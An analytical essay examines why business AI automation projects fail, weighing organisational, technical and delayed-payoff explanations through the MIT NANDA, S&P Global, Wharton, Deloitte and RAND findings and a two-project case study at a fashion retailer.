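# Do AI automation projects in business fail for organisational or technical reasons?

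## What counts as an automation project, a failure and an organisational cause

Firms have long automated work with machines and software, and artificial intelligence (AI) extends this to tasks that earlier software handled badly, such as answering customers' questions, reading letters or writing computer programs. Many firms that try it abandon the project, see no financial gain, or rehire people they had let go. Managers, researchers and AI vendors disagree about why. Some blame how firms run the projects, some blame the AI systems, and others expect most of the projects to pay off later.

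An AI automation project is a firm's effort to have an AI system do, or largely do, work that employees did before. Most business use of AI falls outside this definition. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a US Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered. Of the firms that used AI, 66% used it only to augment tasks, that is, to help workers who still did them. Of the firms that had used AI to replace tasks workers did, 71% had replaced only a small number.

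Whether a system helps people or replaces them depends as much on how they use it as on what it produces. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared two of its products in its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). A typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a product for delegating longer tasks, a typical session that produced a blog post contained one human instruction.

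Three kinds of system come up repeatedly in this debate. A general-purpose tool is an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, that was not built for one particular process. A task-specific tool is a system that a firm builds or buys for one business process. An agent carries out a multi-step task by itself, using other software.

### What firms automate

Customer service is a common starting point for automation. *The state of enterprise AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that financial firms often begin there because support is a large cost and automating it has a proven return. It gives the example of Fin Voice, a telephone agent from the software company Intercom, which resolves an average of 53% of calls from start to finish. A support conversation with a human typically costs $5 to $20 or more. Intercom is OpenAI's customer, so these are a vendor's figures about its own client, but they show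 why automating support appeals to businesses.

Document handling is another kind of automation project. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries and interviewed 15 more. The interviewees said their companies were prioritising data entry, first-level customer support and reconciliation (checking that two sets of records agree).

In software development, firms delegate writing, testing and debugging code to AI. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found coding tasks moving from chat to automated workflows that call the model directly.

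Inspection and other factory work is less common. Bonney and colleagues found that production, distribution and sourcing were among the business functions where AI was used least. One small example comes from a study of AI at work for which Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of that study, mentions a quality inspector at a chemical plant who had no programming experience and used AI to build a program that monitors filtration rates.

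### From idea to production

Suppose a car insurer employs twenty clerks to read repair invoices, check them against customers' policies and enter the amounts to pay. A manager proposes that an AI system do this work. At the idea stage, the insurer has to decide whether it wants lower costs, faster payment or fewer errors, and developers have to learn from the clerks how they really do the work.

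The firm then runs a pilot, a limited trial before it decides whether to rely on the system. Three clerks use the system for two months on a batch of tidy invoices, with no connection to the payment system, and it gets nearly all of the invoices right.

Production is regular use in the firm's real work, and it is much harder than a pilot. The insurer must now connect the system to its policy and payment software, pass security and compliance reviews, monitor the results and pay for upkeep. Some invoices arrive handwritten, incomplete or in another language. Deloitte describes this difference between pilot and production as the reason so many pilots go no further. It says a model that was accurate in testing may handle unusual cases badly at scale, and a project that managers expected to take three months can take 18.

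Someone also has to check the output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The time this takes can go unnoticed in a pilot with three attentive clerks.

### Three meanings of failure

A project can fail in three ways. The firm may abandon it, most often at or soon after the pilot. The firm may keep the system but see no measured return, meaning no improvement in costs, revenue or any other figure it tracks. Or the firm may reverse the project after launch, giving the work back to people and sometimes rehiring those it dismissed.

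A survey could count the same project as a success or a failure, depending on when it is taken and which of these outcomes it measures. Suppose the insurer's system goes into production and saves each clerk five hours a week, but the insurer has never recorded how long an invoice takes, and its wage bill stays the same. Nobody has abandoned the project, yet it has no measured return. The finance director then dismisses ten clerks, and the savings appear in the accounts at once. Six months later, disputes over wrong payments have piled up, and the insurer rehires seven of the clerks.

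Something similar to the first half of this story happened at a company in the Anthropic interviews. Huxiu reports that an executive there discovered employees were hiding from their employer the ten hours a week that AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

A company may abandon a project without much having gone wrong. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI, worked out what it would cost, and dropped the idea. Companies run pilots partly to make decisions like that one. Other projects end without any decision. INFORMS (2026), the professional society for operations research and analytics, describes systems that staff use for six months and then stop using. Those should also count as abandoned, although a survey of cancellations would probably miss them.

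Writers on the subject often conflate these meanings. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, distinguishes two well-known statistics, MIT's NANDA initiative's finding that 95% of generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit and loss, and a figure from an S&P Global survey on companies that abandoned most of their AI initiatives. *The Three-Ring Architecture* (2026) cites the MIT figure as the share of initiatives that "fail to reach production". That is a different claim, because a system can run in production for years without anyone measuring a return.

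### Organisational and technical causes

An organisational cause is one that the firm could remove by changing its goals, processes, incentives or staffing while keeping the same AI system. A technical cause is one that a more capable or reliable AI system would remove without any change to the firm. "System" here includes both the model and the software around it. A project can have causes of both kinds, and sometimes removing either would have been enough to prevent the failure.

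Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025) describes a fairly clear-cut case. Between 2019 and 2023, three Stanford researchers worked alongside a multinational fashion company's software developers. The developers first built a successful AI tool for allocating products to stores. The same team then built a tool to improve the stores' ratio of sales to payroll costs, but it failed.

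About ten specialists, all with the same boss, handled allocation in much the same way and saw the tool as help with their main job. The retail tool depended on nearly 200 store managers who reported to different bosses. Many of these managers thought the ratio was peripheral to running a store, and each store had its own customers and staff. The developers never found a clear group of experts to learn from.

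The same team worked on both projects and the success came first, so neither talent nor inexperience explains the difference. The researchers suggested that a narrower project, aimed at the 10 or 20 worst-performing stores, might have done better. That would have changed the goal but not the technology, so the cause was organisational. A system that adapted itself to each store might also have helped, but the researchers had none to compare. They chose these two projects for how well the pair illustrated the pattern, so the comparison cannot show how common the pattern is.

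Failures involving poor company data are harder to classify. Suppose the insurer's policy records use three incompatible sets of codes, left over from mergers. The cause is organisational because the insurer could clean up the records and keep its system, but it is also technical because a better system might work out the codes unaided. If nobody ever recorded which repairs a policy covers, however, no model can supply that fact, and only the organisational remedy is left. And if cleaning the records would cost more than the system could save, the insurer is right to stop, and it would be odd to call that bad management.

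Published classifications differ on whether bad data counts as an organisational cause. *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, treats data problems as separate from leadership failures. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) takes RAND's five root causes and counts only one as technical: attempts to use AI on problems it cannot yet solve. That makes bad data an organisational cause, which seems right for missing records but doubtful for complete but messy ones, which better models may be able to handle.

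Suppose the insurer's tool does not retain corrections. A clerk fixes its reading of one garage's invoices on Monday, and the same error returns on Tuesday. A system that remembered corrections would remove the problem without any change by the insurer, so the cause is technical. The insurer could partly solve the problem with its current tool by writing the corrections into standing instructions. OpenAI found that many of the most widely deployed custom versions of ChatGPT package a firm's knowledge for reuse in a similar way. This works for rules that someone can write down, but much less well for tacit knowledge, which is what experienced workers know how to do but have not written down.

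This case explains some of the confusion over the MIT report, which named tools that do not learn as a main obstacle. Investors read the report as a verdict against AI in general, but Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) objected that the research did not quite say that. A tool without memory has a technical fault even when its model is capable, and suppliers can fix that fault. Anthropic's *Agents you can coach* (2026), for example, describes how Asana, which makes work-management software, runs agents with shared memory. If a firm keeps an older tool when better ones are on sale, its failure still has a technical cause, even though a manager chose the tool, because the test identifies what would have to change rather than who is to blame.

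Finally, a system may work while staff refuse to use it. Leaders surveyed by Deloitte put the share of non-technical workers who actively distrust and avoid AI at 4%, with another 21% who would rather not use it but will if they have to. The leaders may not know how their staff behave. Training or different incentives could end a refusal, which suggests an organisational cause, but the classification depends on why staff refuse. If the clerks avoid the system because it misreads one invoice in twenty and they have to answer for the mistakes, a more reliable system would win them over, and the cause is at least partly technical. If they avoid it because they expect to lose their jobs once it works, a better model could make them more reluctant.

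### The three positions and what each predicts

The organisational position is that most failures have organisational causes, such as vague goals, unchanged processes or misjudgements about which workers a firm can do without, and that a better model would not prevent them. If this is right, the same model should do well in some firms and badly in others, depending on how they are managed. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), which draws on its author's consulting work, reports that initiatives repeatedly stalled at the same organisational points and that model capability was not what stopped them. However, firms tend to call in consultants for organisational problems, so these cases may overrepresent such failures.

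The technical position is that most failures occur because the systems cannot yet do the work reliably. If a system handles the ordinary cases but fails on the rest, people have to find and fix its errors, which can use up the savings. If this position is right, success rates should rise as models improve, even in firms that change nothing else.

On the delayed-payoff position, most apparent failures are the costly early phase of an investment that pays off later. AI needs complementary investment in training, process redesign and data, and the costs come before the benefits. On this view, performance follows a J-curve, falling after a firm adopts the technology and then rising above where it started. OpenAI points out that steam engines and semiconductors created much of their value only after firms had put them to use on a large scale, though OpenAI sells AI and so has an interest in customers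 being patient.

These predictions overlap in practice because models improve while firms learn, so a success rate that rises over time fits the technical and delayed-payoff positions equally well. Telling them apart requires evidence that holds either the model or the firm constant. A firm can also make the delayed-payoff position false in its own case. If the insurer gives up at the bottom of the curve, it has paid the costs and will never see the gains.

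### Why the answer matters

How a manager should respond to a disappointing project depends on which position is correct. If the cause is organisational, the firm should change its goals or processes, because buying a newer model would waste money. If the cause is technical, waiting for a better system is sensible, because reorganising the department around one that cannot do the work makes things worse. If the payoff is merely late, the manager should keep spending, though managers of hopeless projects would also like to believe that the payoff is merely late.

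How long a failed automation project protects workers' jobs depends on why it failed. A technical obstacle may last only until the next model, whereas an organisational one lasts until the employer reorganises, which can take years or happen in one restructuring. Layoffs are also a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. The companies in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) described few layoffs but reduced hiring. According to Huxiu, two thirds had cut back hiring because of AI, while only two companies had eliminated posts and dismissed people because of automation. All the companies were Claude customers, so they are not typical of business in general, but the pattern suggests that job seekers may feel the effects before people who already have jobs.

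Forecasters of AI's economic effect have to decide how closely use will follow capability. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive model of the US economy in 2030, has separate inputs for how capable AI will be and how extensively the economy will use it. On the technical position, a forecast of capability largely determines the forecast of use, but on the organisational position, use could lag for years even if capability advances quickly. In Deloitte's survey, 36% of firms thought that AI would fully automate at least a tenth of their jobs within a year, and 84% had not redesigned any jobs around it, so the firms seem to expect fast results without much reorganisation.

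## How many projects fail, and what the figures count

The best-known figure in this debate, that 95% of AI projects fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, which Project NANDA published in July 2025. NANDA began at the MIT Media Lab and develops protocols that let AI agents work with one another. The report draws on a review of more than 300 public AI initiatives, interviews with people at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

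The 95% figure still circulates. In November 2026, *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time* (Blake, 2026) presented it as the share of company pilots with no measurable effect on profit and loss.

The NANDA report uses the number for three different claims. It opens by saying that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI. It also says that about 5% of pilots bring in millions of dollars, and its chart shows that 5% of organisations had successfully introduced a task-specific tool. The claim in the chart is much narrower than the other two, and it is the only one that comes with a breakdown.

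### The funnel behind the 5%

The chart shows how many organisations looked into a tool, how many piloted one, and how many succeeded. The percentages below are shares of all the organisations, and the last column shows successes divided by pilots.

| Kind of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Succeeded | Successes per pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 80% | 50% | 40% | 4 in 5 |
| Task-specific | 60% | 20% | 5% | 1 in 4 |

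The one-in-twenty success rate counts all of these organisations, including the 80% that never piloted a task-specific tool. Among those that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded. In a 2026 video for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin points out that the NANDA report misreads its own chart in the same way as the journalists did.

Raynovich, in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, objected that the chart doesn't show what each percentage is a percentage of. The general-purpose row makes it fairly clear that the percentages are of all the organisations. If each figure applied only to the organisations remaining from the previous stage, just 16% of all organisations (80% of 50% of 40%) would have rolled out a general-purpose tool. But according to BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025), nearly 40% of companies in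 the NANDA research had done so.

NANDA counted a task-specific tool as a success if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or on profit and loss. Wiblin adds that the effect had to appear within six months. The test is demanding, because a tool that broke even, helped a little or needed a year to pay off would fail. But it is lax about evidence, because a remark was enough and nobody had to check the accounts. A tool could also pass by improving productivity without affecting profit.

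The sample is also very small. If the chart describes the 52 organisations interviewed, as Wiblin thinks likely, about ten of them piloted a task-specific tool and two or three succeeded. For three successes in ten pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. "One in four" corrects the arithmetic, but it is no more reliable than "one in twenty" as an estimate for business in general.

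Two other figures in the report fit badly with the headline 95%. BigDATAwire reports that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and internal builds about 33%, so the combined rate must be at least about 33%. Unless the figures come from different sets of projects, some tools must have gone into use without anyone reporting a marked effect. BigDATAwire's article nevertheless opens by describing the 95% as pilots that never reached production.

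### NANDA's explanation of the failures

The NANDA report attributes the divide between the few successes and the rest to companies' approach, not to model quality. Many commentators took this as support for the organisational position. But the core barrier the report names, tools that do not learn from feedback or keep context, is technical.

The phrase "learning gap" hides this problem because it can be read in two ways. Fortune took it to mean that people and organisations did not understand how to use the tools or how to design work around them. BigDATAwire describes systems that cannot remember or adapt, and says the report never resolves whether the tools or the companies are at fault.

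The leaders NANDA surveyed ranked unwillingness to adopt new tools as the greatest barrier and the quality of the models' output as the second greatest. According to Fortune, executives tended to think the models were not capable enough, but the researchers disagreed. They may have been right, since a manager who defined a task badly could easily blame the system. But to show it, the researchers would need a comparison, such as the same model doing well under one manager and badly under another.

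The two highest-ranked barriers are also related, because staff who have seen a tool make mistakes have a good reason not to adopt it. The report found that staff at over 90% of the companies regularly used AI for their work, often through personal accounts. People who choose to use ChatGPT every day are open to AI in general, but they seem to have found the company's own tool worse, or harder to fit into their work.

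Some of the other findings favour the organisational position. About 70% of budgets went to sales and marketing, where results are easier to measure, although automating back-office work often brought better returns. A firm could change how it divides its budget without changing its AI system. Medium-sized companies often went from pilot to full use in about 90 days, while large enterprises could take nine months. Both could buy much the same models, so the delay probably came from the large enterprises themselves, although their older software and larger scale may also have made the rollout harder.

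### The critics and the replies

Kevin Werbach, who teaches legal studies and business ethics at the Wharton School, made the most widely quoted criticism within days of the first headlines. Werbach (2025), in *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence*, wrote that he had read the document several times and could not find where the 95% came from. The interview questions included one about return on investment, but the authors did not publish the answers. They described their figures as "directionally accurate" and based on interviews, not on official company reporting. Werbach replied that 95% of organisations getting zero return is a specific factual claim and cannot be merely directional. He asked NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

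Wiblin filled in a form on NANDA's website to get the document but received nothing, and eventually found it in someone else's post. He thinks the difficulty of getting a copy helped errors spread. For example, Fortune reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, two to three times the real numbers, and other outlets repeated its figures.

Critics also questioned the authors' interests. Wiblin said all four worked on AI agents, two at MIT, one at Microsoft and one at a startup. Their report recommended agents that learn and remember, and named NANDA's own project as a way to get them. Fortune mentioned the same incentive but saw no sign that NANDA had skewed its results. Such an incentive would give the authors a reason to stress the faults of existing tools, which makes it more striking that so many readers blamed management.

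The two MIT academics among the authors did not answer later questions about their method. Tod Machover, faculty director of the Media Lab, called the report preliminary and said its authors had posted it briefly to invite feedback. In December 2025, MIT's media relations office confirmed that MIT investigators had taken part and said the work was unpublished. Neither Machover nor the office explained in their replies how the authors arrived at 95%.

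Some of the counter-evidence is weak. Raynovich argued that the 95% figure could not be right because his firm had collected more than 130 case studies of companies that gained from AI. But he admitted that his firm had looked for successes, so the case studies can't show how often projects fail. Werbach was more careful, noting that the projects were not necessarily succeeding just because the report could not show widespread failure.

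### How many projects companies abandon

Fortune compared the 95% with two other figures. One came from the consultancy Capgemini, whose 2023 research put the share of AI pilots that never got into production at 88%. Fortune also said that 42% of generative AI pilots were abandoned, citing S&P Global, a financial data company that also sells market research. But the 42% in S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) is the share of companies that abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. S&P Global also found that the average company scrapped 46% of the projects it had tested.

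The later of the two surveys covered 1,006 mid-level and senior staff, in IT and other departments, in North America and Europe. The analysts asked them what percentage of proof-of-concept AI projects (roughly, pilots) their organisation abandoned before production. This is a clearer definition of failure than NANDA's, and it covers older kinds of AI as well as generative AI. But the answers are individuals' estimates, and some respondents may have seen only their own department's projects.

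S&P Global carried out the surveys in late 2023 and late 2024, so the 42% describes projects that used models from 2024 or earlier. Writers who cite these figures often date them later than the surveys. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Shah, 2026), for example, assigns the 17% from the 2023 survey to 2024.

The jump from 17% to 42% also looks less dramatic beside an older figure. Months before ChatGPT appeared, S&P Global (2022) reported that 39% of machine-learning projects were abandoned at proof of concept. If the surveys are comparable, the average rate rose by only seven points in about three years. The share of companies that drop *most* of their projects can change much faster than the average, because a company that goes from dropping 48% to dropping 52% is newly counted. S&P Global's analysts describe a downward trend before the latest rise, so the rate may have fallen and then risen again.

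Over the same year, the share of respondents whose organisations had introduced generative AI, in some departments or throughout, rose from 41% to 60%. Many companies must have started more pilots, dropped a good number and kept the rest. S&P Global's analysts attributed the higher abandonment rate to pressure to deliver quickly, which would be an organisational cause. Their own comparison supports this only weakly, because a company's failure rate had no apparent connection with how much weight it gave to delivery time when choosing projects.

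When choosing projects, only 42% of companies with above-average failure rates considered whether the necessary data was available, against 54% of those with below-average rates. Companies with above-average failure rates were also 36% more likely than the overall sample to name staff resistance as a concern, and 41% more likely to name customer resistance. The analysts concluded that many companies had explained AI's value badly or used it for the wrong work. Customers may equally have resisted because the systems gave them wrong answers. Across the whole survey, tight budgets and doubts about accuracy were the most common challenges, at 29% each.

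Among the same respondents, 46% of organisations that had invested in generative AI saw no strong positive effect on any of seven objectives, such as efficiency, revenue and customer satisfaction. Yet 76% reported at least some positive effect on revenue growth and 74% on managing costs. The survey could therefore be cited for a failure rate of 46% or a success rate of 76%, depending on whether success requires a strong positive effect or just some positive effect.

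Those positive shares had each fallen by five percentage points in a year. S&P Global (2025), in a summary of the same research, called this surprising because many people had expected returns to improve as models got better and companies gained experience. The fall is only mild evidence against a simple version of both the technical and the delayed-payoff positions, because many new users, all at the start of their projects, would pull the average down even if every older user was doing better.

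### Why Wharton found success

A far more favourable survey, *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025), appeared in October 2025. In it, 74% of senior decision-makers reported a positive return on their organisation's generative AI. The 801 respondents worked for American companies with at least 1,000 employees and more than $50 million in revenue. They answered in June and July 2025, just after NANDA finished its research. A research centre at Wharton, where Werbach also works, sponsored the survey, and the consultancy GBK Collective carried it out. Korst is a partner at GBK and also founded an AI consultancy.

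The survey asked what the return had been "based on internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership". The 74% therefore measures opinion inside companies, and opinion varied with rank. Eighty-one per cent of vice-presidents and more senior executives saw a positive return, compared with 69% of middle managers, who were also twice as likely to think it was too early to tell. Middle managers are usually closer to the work, but senior executives may see savings across the company that a single manager does not.

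Most companies said they measured the return formally, but their measures were often not financial. Among the 748 respondents whose organisations measured returns, 46% said they tracked profits or losses from generative AI, and 47% tracked employees' engagement or productivity through figures such as clicks and hours of use. A company could honestly report a positive return from such figures without having found any effect on its profits.

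The results also differed by company size and industry. Only 57% of companies with revenue of $2 billion or more reported a positive return, compared with 80% of those with revenue between $250 million and $2 billion. A quarter of the larger companies said it was too early to judge. This agrees with NANDA's finding that large enterprises move slowly, and both the organisational and the delayed-payoff positions can explain it. The share of companies reporting a positive return ranged from 88% in technology and telecommunications to 54% in retail. Technology companies may manage AI better, but they also have more programming and other digital work, which the models of 2025 already did well.

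Wharton's 74% and NANDA's 95% differ partly because the two studies defined success differently. Wharton's 74% were respondents who reported any positive return from generative AI, including assistants such as ChatGPT. NANDA's 5% covered only task-specific tools with a marked and sustained effect. A company that saw a positive return from giving its staff ChatGPT but never bought a task-specific tool would be in both Wharton's 74% and NANDA's 95%.

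### Surveys from 2026

Two sources report the 25% figure from Deloitte's 2026 survey differently. The News International's *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds* (2026) gives it as a share of pilots, while Blake gives it as a share of organisations. These shares are not interchangeable, because one organisation may run two pilots and another two hundred. The figure also does not confirm NANDA's one success in four pilots, because a pilot can reach production without having a marked effect.

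The IT services company HCLTech surveyed 467 senior executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion. They expected nearly 43% of major AI initiatives to fail, according to Digitalisation World's *43% of enterprise AI initiatives may fail as leaders face shrinking timelines*. This is close to S&P Global's 42%, but HCLTech's figure is a forecast about initiatives, while S&P Global's is a count of companies. HCLTech also sells help with AI projects, so it benefits when clients worry about them.

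In November 2026, *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reported a finding that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. This is the most direct recent support for the organisational position. It identifies a cause as well as an outcome, but it does not show that unclear goals explain most failures, because a firm could drop one project for that reason and ten others because the system made mistakes.

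Blake cites research by Everest Group and Lean Solutions Group in which only 19% of organisations had significantly redesigned their workflows for people and AI to work together. This shows that a lack of redesign, an alleged cause of failure, is common, but not how much failure it causes. If the Wharton figure is even roughly right, many companies that have not redesigned their work still believe they are getting a return.

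Suppose the car insurer from earlier runs four pilots. It puts the invoice reader into production and drops the other three, one of them because nobody could agree on its purpose. As before, the clerks save five hours a week each and the accounts show no change. S&P Global would count the insurer among the 42% that abandoned most of their initiatives, and it would also be one of the firms in Hale's report that dropped a project over unclear goals. A vice-president who had heard about the hours saved would probably have told Wharton that the return was positive. NANDA's classification would depend on whether somebody described the effect as marked in an interview.

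### Comparison with ordinary IT projects

Companies also abandon IT projects that don't involve AI, so a failure rate for AI projects means little without a comparison. The usual comparison, which Shah repeats from RAND's 2024 study, is that more than 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate of other technology projects. RAND was quoting an existing estimate, and its own evidence came from interviews about why projects fail.

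Taken literally, the estimate implies that about 40% of ordinary IT projects fail. S&P Global's average of 46% of AI projects abandoned would then be only slightly worse than normal, while NANDA's headline figure would be far worse. How AI projects compare depends almost entirely on what counts as failure. It also matters what stage the projects have reached. Companies expect to drop some of their pilots, but by the time a company starts replacing its payroll system, it has usually committed to finishing. A fair comparison would follow AI and other projects from the same stage, in similar companies, with one definition of failure.

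If AI projects did fail twice as often as other IT projects, vague goals and weak support from executives could not by themselves explain the difference, because they affect every kind of IT project. Either the technology would have to be less dependable, or AI would have to make special demands on organisations, such as cleaner data, more checking or larger changes to people's jobs.

The claim that 77% of AI failures have organisational causes and 23% have technical ones often appears without a named study to support it. References to a "RAND study of 2,400 projects" may come from confusing two sources, since Sneider (2026) credits a set of more than 2,400 initiatives to the firm Pertama Partners. Sneider reports that the median failed project in that set showed 2.3 overlapping patterns of failure. If failures usually have more than one cause, any split between organisational and technical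 failures that adds up to 100% depends on which cause someone chose to count.

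## The case that organisations are to blame

The argument for the organisational position has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems can already do the tasks that firms give them, or at least a useful version of those tasks.
2. Firms often choose tasks badly, cannot tell whether they have gained, or dismiss staff they still need.
3. These mistakes cause most of the failures.
4. Therefore most failed projects would have succeeded if the firm had changed and kept the same AI system.

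There is plenty of evidence that firms make such mistakes, but it is harder to show that the mistakes caused the failures, because a badly run project may also use a system that would not have worked anyway. Supporters often assume that the systems can do the work. Brown University's *Why most AI deployments fail* (2026), written for business leaders, simply asserts that technical capability is not the problem. The claim that firms choose tasks badly weakens this assumption, since such firms will sometimes choose a task that the system cannot do.

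Unclear goals come before the other mistakes. A firm that has not decided what it wants from a system cannot measure whether the system delivers it, and will struggle to work out whose jobs the system makes unnecessary.

### The RAND interviews

The most widely cited evidence on unclear goals is an August 2024 study that RAND carried out for the US Department of Defense. RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers, about 50 from industry and the rest from universities. All had at least five years' experience building AI models, so many of the projects they described probably predated ChatGPT and used models that the firms had trained themselves.

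RAND drew five root causes of failure from the interviews: people misunderstood or badly explained the problem the AI was meant to solve; the organisation lacked the data to train a model; it cared more about using the latest technology than about helping its users; it lacked the infrastructure to manage data and put models into use; or the problem was too difficult for AI.

CodeConductor's *AI Development and Agile Practices Clash, Study Finds* reports that RAND called misunderstandings about a project's purpose the most common reason for failure. RAND based that ranking on interviews, so it depends on what people remembered and chose to mention. RAND also quoted the 80% failure rate rather than measuring it, so the ranking doesn't show that most of those failures were due to the lack of a clear purpose.

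ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* recounts RAND's example of an unclear goal. Business leaders ask for an algorithm to set a product's price. The developers don't know the commercial background, so they build one that finds the price that sells the most items, but the leaders needed the price with the greatest profit margin.

Suppose a shop buys lamps for $20 each. At $22 it sells 100 a week and makes $200, and at $30 it sells 60 and makes $600. An algorithm designed to maximise the number of lamps sold will set the price at $22, even if it predicts demand perfectly. The firm could fix this by giving the same model a different target, so the cause is organisational.

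Even RAND's correction could be misunderstood. If the shop could sell five lamps a week at $60, that price would give the greatest margin per lamp but a weekly profit of only $200. A manager who asks for the greatest margin probably means the greatest total profit.

Other interviewees described projects that did not need AI. One said managers sometimes told his teams to apply AI to data when "a few simple if-then rules" could have captured the main patterns. Leaders also changed priorities before a model reached production, and many expected results in weeks when the work took months or longer. RAND advised leaders to commit each team to one problem for at least a year.

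Some of the data problems were organisational too. An online shop might record which links its customers clicked, but not what else was on the screen or what they had searched for. Developers then can't tell which products a customer saw and passed over, whatever model they use. Ten of the industry interviewees also complained about rigid versions of agile development, in which programmers work in short, fixed phases. These phases suit AI projects badly because nobody can predict how long exploring a new dataset will take.

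RAND's list does not show how many projects failed from each of its five causes, so even if four of the causes are mainly organisational, they may not account for four fifths of failures. Problems too difficult for AI could account for half of the failures or for very few. The balance between organisational and technical causes has probably also changed since the interviews. A firm that buys a ready-trained model needs less data of its own, but it still has to decide what to use the model for.

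Many ordinary IT projects fail even though they use proven technology, which indirectly supports the organisational position. IP Carrier's *More than 80% of AI Projects Fail, Rand Study Finds* (2024) cites a World Bank estimate that 71% of large information and communication projects fail or partly fail, and a McKinsey finding that large IT projects deliver 56% less value than predicted. The article concludes that failure reflects the human and organisational context more than the value of AI.

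These figures include partial failures and cover large projects, so they are a poor guide to AI pilots. But they show that a firm's project can fail even when the software works.

### Two projects at one fashion company

RAND's interviewees described projects from memory. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (Vendraminelli, Narayanan and Karunakaran, 2024) is a first-hand account of the two projects at a fashion company that Stanford HAI summarised. The company's name in the paper, Weave, is a pseudonym. Vendraminelli joined the AI developers as an observer and spent about 500 hours on the projects, attending meetings, visiting stores and reading internal messages.

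Weave's developers reported directly to the chief operating officer, so they did not have to compete with other departments for money. But this arrangement gave them no authority over the people whose work they needed to understand.

The successful project ran from May 2020 to May 2022. Each week Weave sent about 5,000 products to roughly 180 North American stores, and some stores received more than they could sell while others ran out. Ten specialists, called allocators, decided which products went to which stores. Their boss emailed them to introduce the developers and told them to offer times for interviews.

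The allocators all used the same software and all complained that its sales forecasts were poor, so they kept overriding them. This gave the developers a well-defined problem. They replaced the forecasting formula, a weighted moving average, with a neural network and left the allocators' screens unchanged. After checking the new forecasts against past sales, they tested them with a few allocators in the summer of 2021. Those allocators' decisions measurably improved, and by early 2022 every allocator had the tool.

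The second project, on sales per dollar of payroll, began in July 2021. Finance managers suspected that some store managers were scheduling too many hours. The developers sorted the stores into nine groups and picked one manager from each to interview. The store managers answered to 36 district managers, so the developers had to go through regional and then district managers to arrange each interview, and they reached five of the nine store managers.

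The three groups of managers described different tasks. The finance managers wanted to keep payroll below a set percentage of sales. The district managers wanted staffing to follow the number of customers coming in. The store managers cared most about keeping their experienced full-time staff happy, which meant always giving them 40 hours a week.

The finance team already had a spreadsheet for limiting hours, but store managers did not take it very seriously. One admitted to entering numbers until it showed the 5% target. Another scheduled 2,116 hours in a week when the spreadsheet recommended at most 1,814.

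After nearly a year, the developers settled on the finance team's goal, largely because that team had been the most involved. They had doubts about the goal, because sales depend partly on how many staff are in the store, so it seemed backwards to set staffing as a share of sales. They built a tool that classified stores by past performance to help the finance team adjust each store's payroll target.

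In a trial at 20 stores, neither revenue nor costs changed compared with a control group, and the managers seemed to ignore the tool. Weave scrapped it in November 2023 and began looking for one to buy.

Vendraminelli and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to three features of the work. One is jurisdictional clarity, which means that one group controls how to do a task and answers to a single chain of command. The allocators had that control, while three groups at Weave disagreed about how to schedule staff.

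Task centrality is how much a task matters to the people who do it. The allocators kept asking about the tool and suggesting what it should do. By contrast, the researchers ranked scheduling eighth among eleven duties of a store manager. On one visit, the developers waited almost half an hour and then saw only an assistant manager, because the manager was busy with the window displays.

The researchers also looked at how much the task varied between the people doing it. One developer said that talking to one allocator was like talking to another. Stores varied far more. The smallest had two people working at a time, while the largest had more than 70 on the roster. Some stores often served bulk buyers who needed little help from staff.

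Weave's scheduling problem was harder to fix than the one in RAND's pricing example. In the pricing case, somebody knew the goal but failed to pass it on, and a good AI assistant might have asked whether the shop wanted volume or profit. Weave had no agreed goal. An AI system could perhaps have questioned all 180 store managers, whereas the developers reached only five, but the answers would still have been incompatible, and it was the executives' job to choose between them.

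### What the two projects can prove

The scheduling tool is good evidence that such organisational failures happen. The store managers ignored its output, so a more accurate version would probably not have helped. The evidence that it made no difference comes from a trial with a control group, which is more reliable than an interviewee's opinion.

The comparison between the two projects is weaker evidence. They had the same developers and employer but different technical problems. Forecasting sales is a standard prediction problem, and the developers could check each forecast against what the stores sold. They could not check a staff schedule this way, because no record shows what a store would have sold with different staff on the floor. Someone who blames technical causes could argue that the forecasting project succeeded because its problem was easier.

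The three features also occurred together, so the study cannot show which mattered most, or whether one alone would have made the project fail. The projects overlapped by about ten months, and the allocation tool was only in its first trial when the scheduling work began. The developers therefore started the second project with less proven experience, and perhaps less time, than one might assume from the order of the projects.

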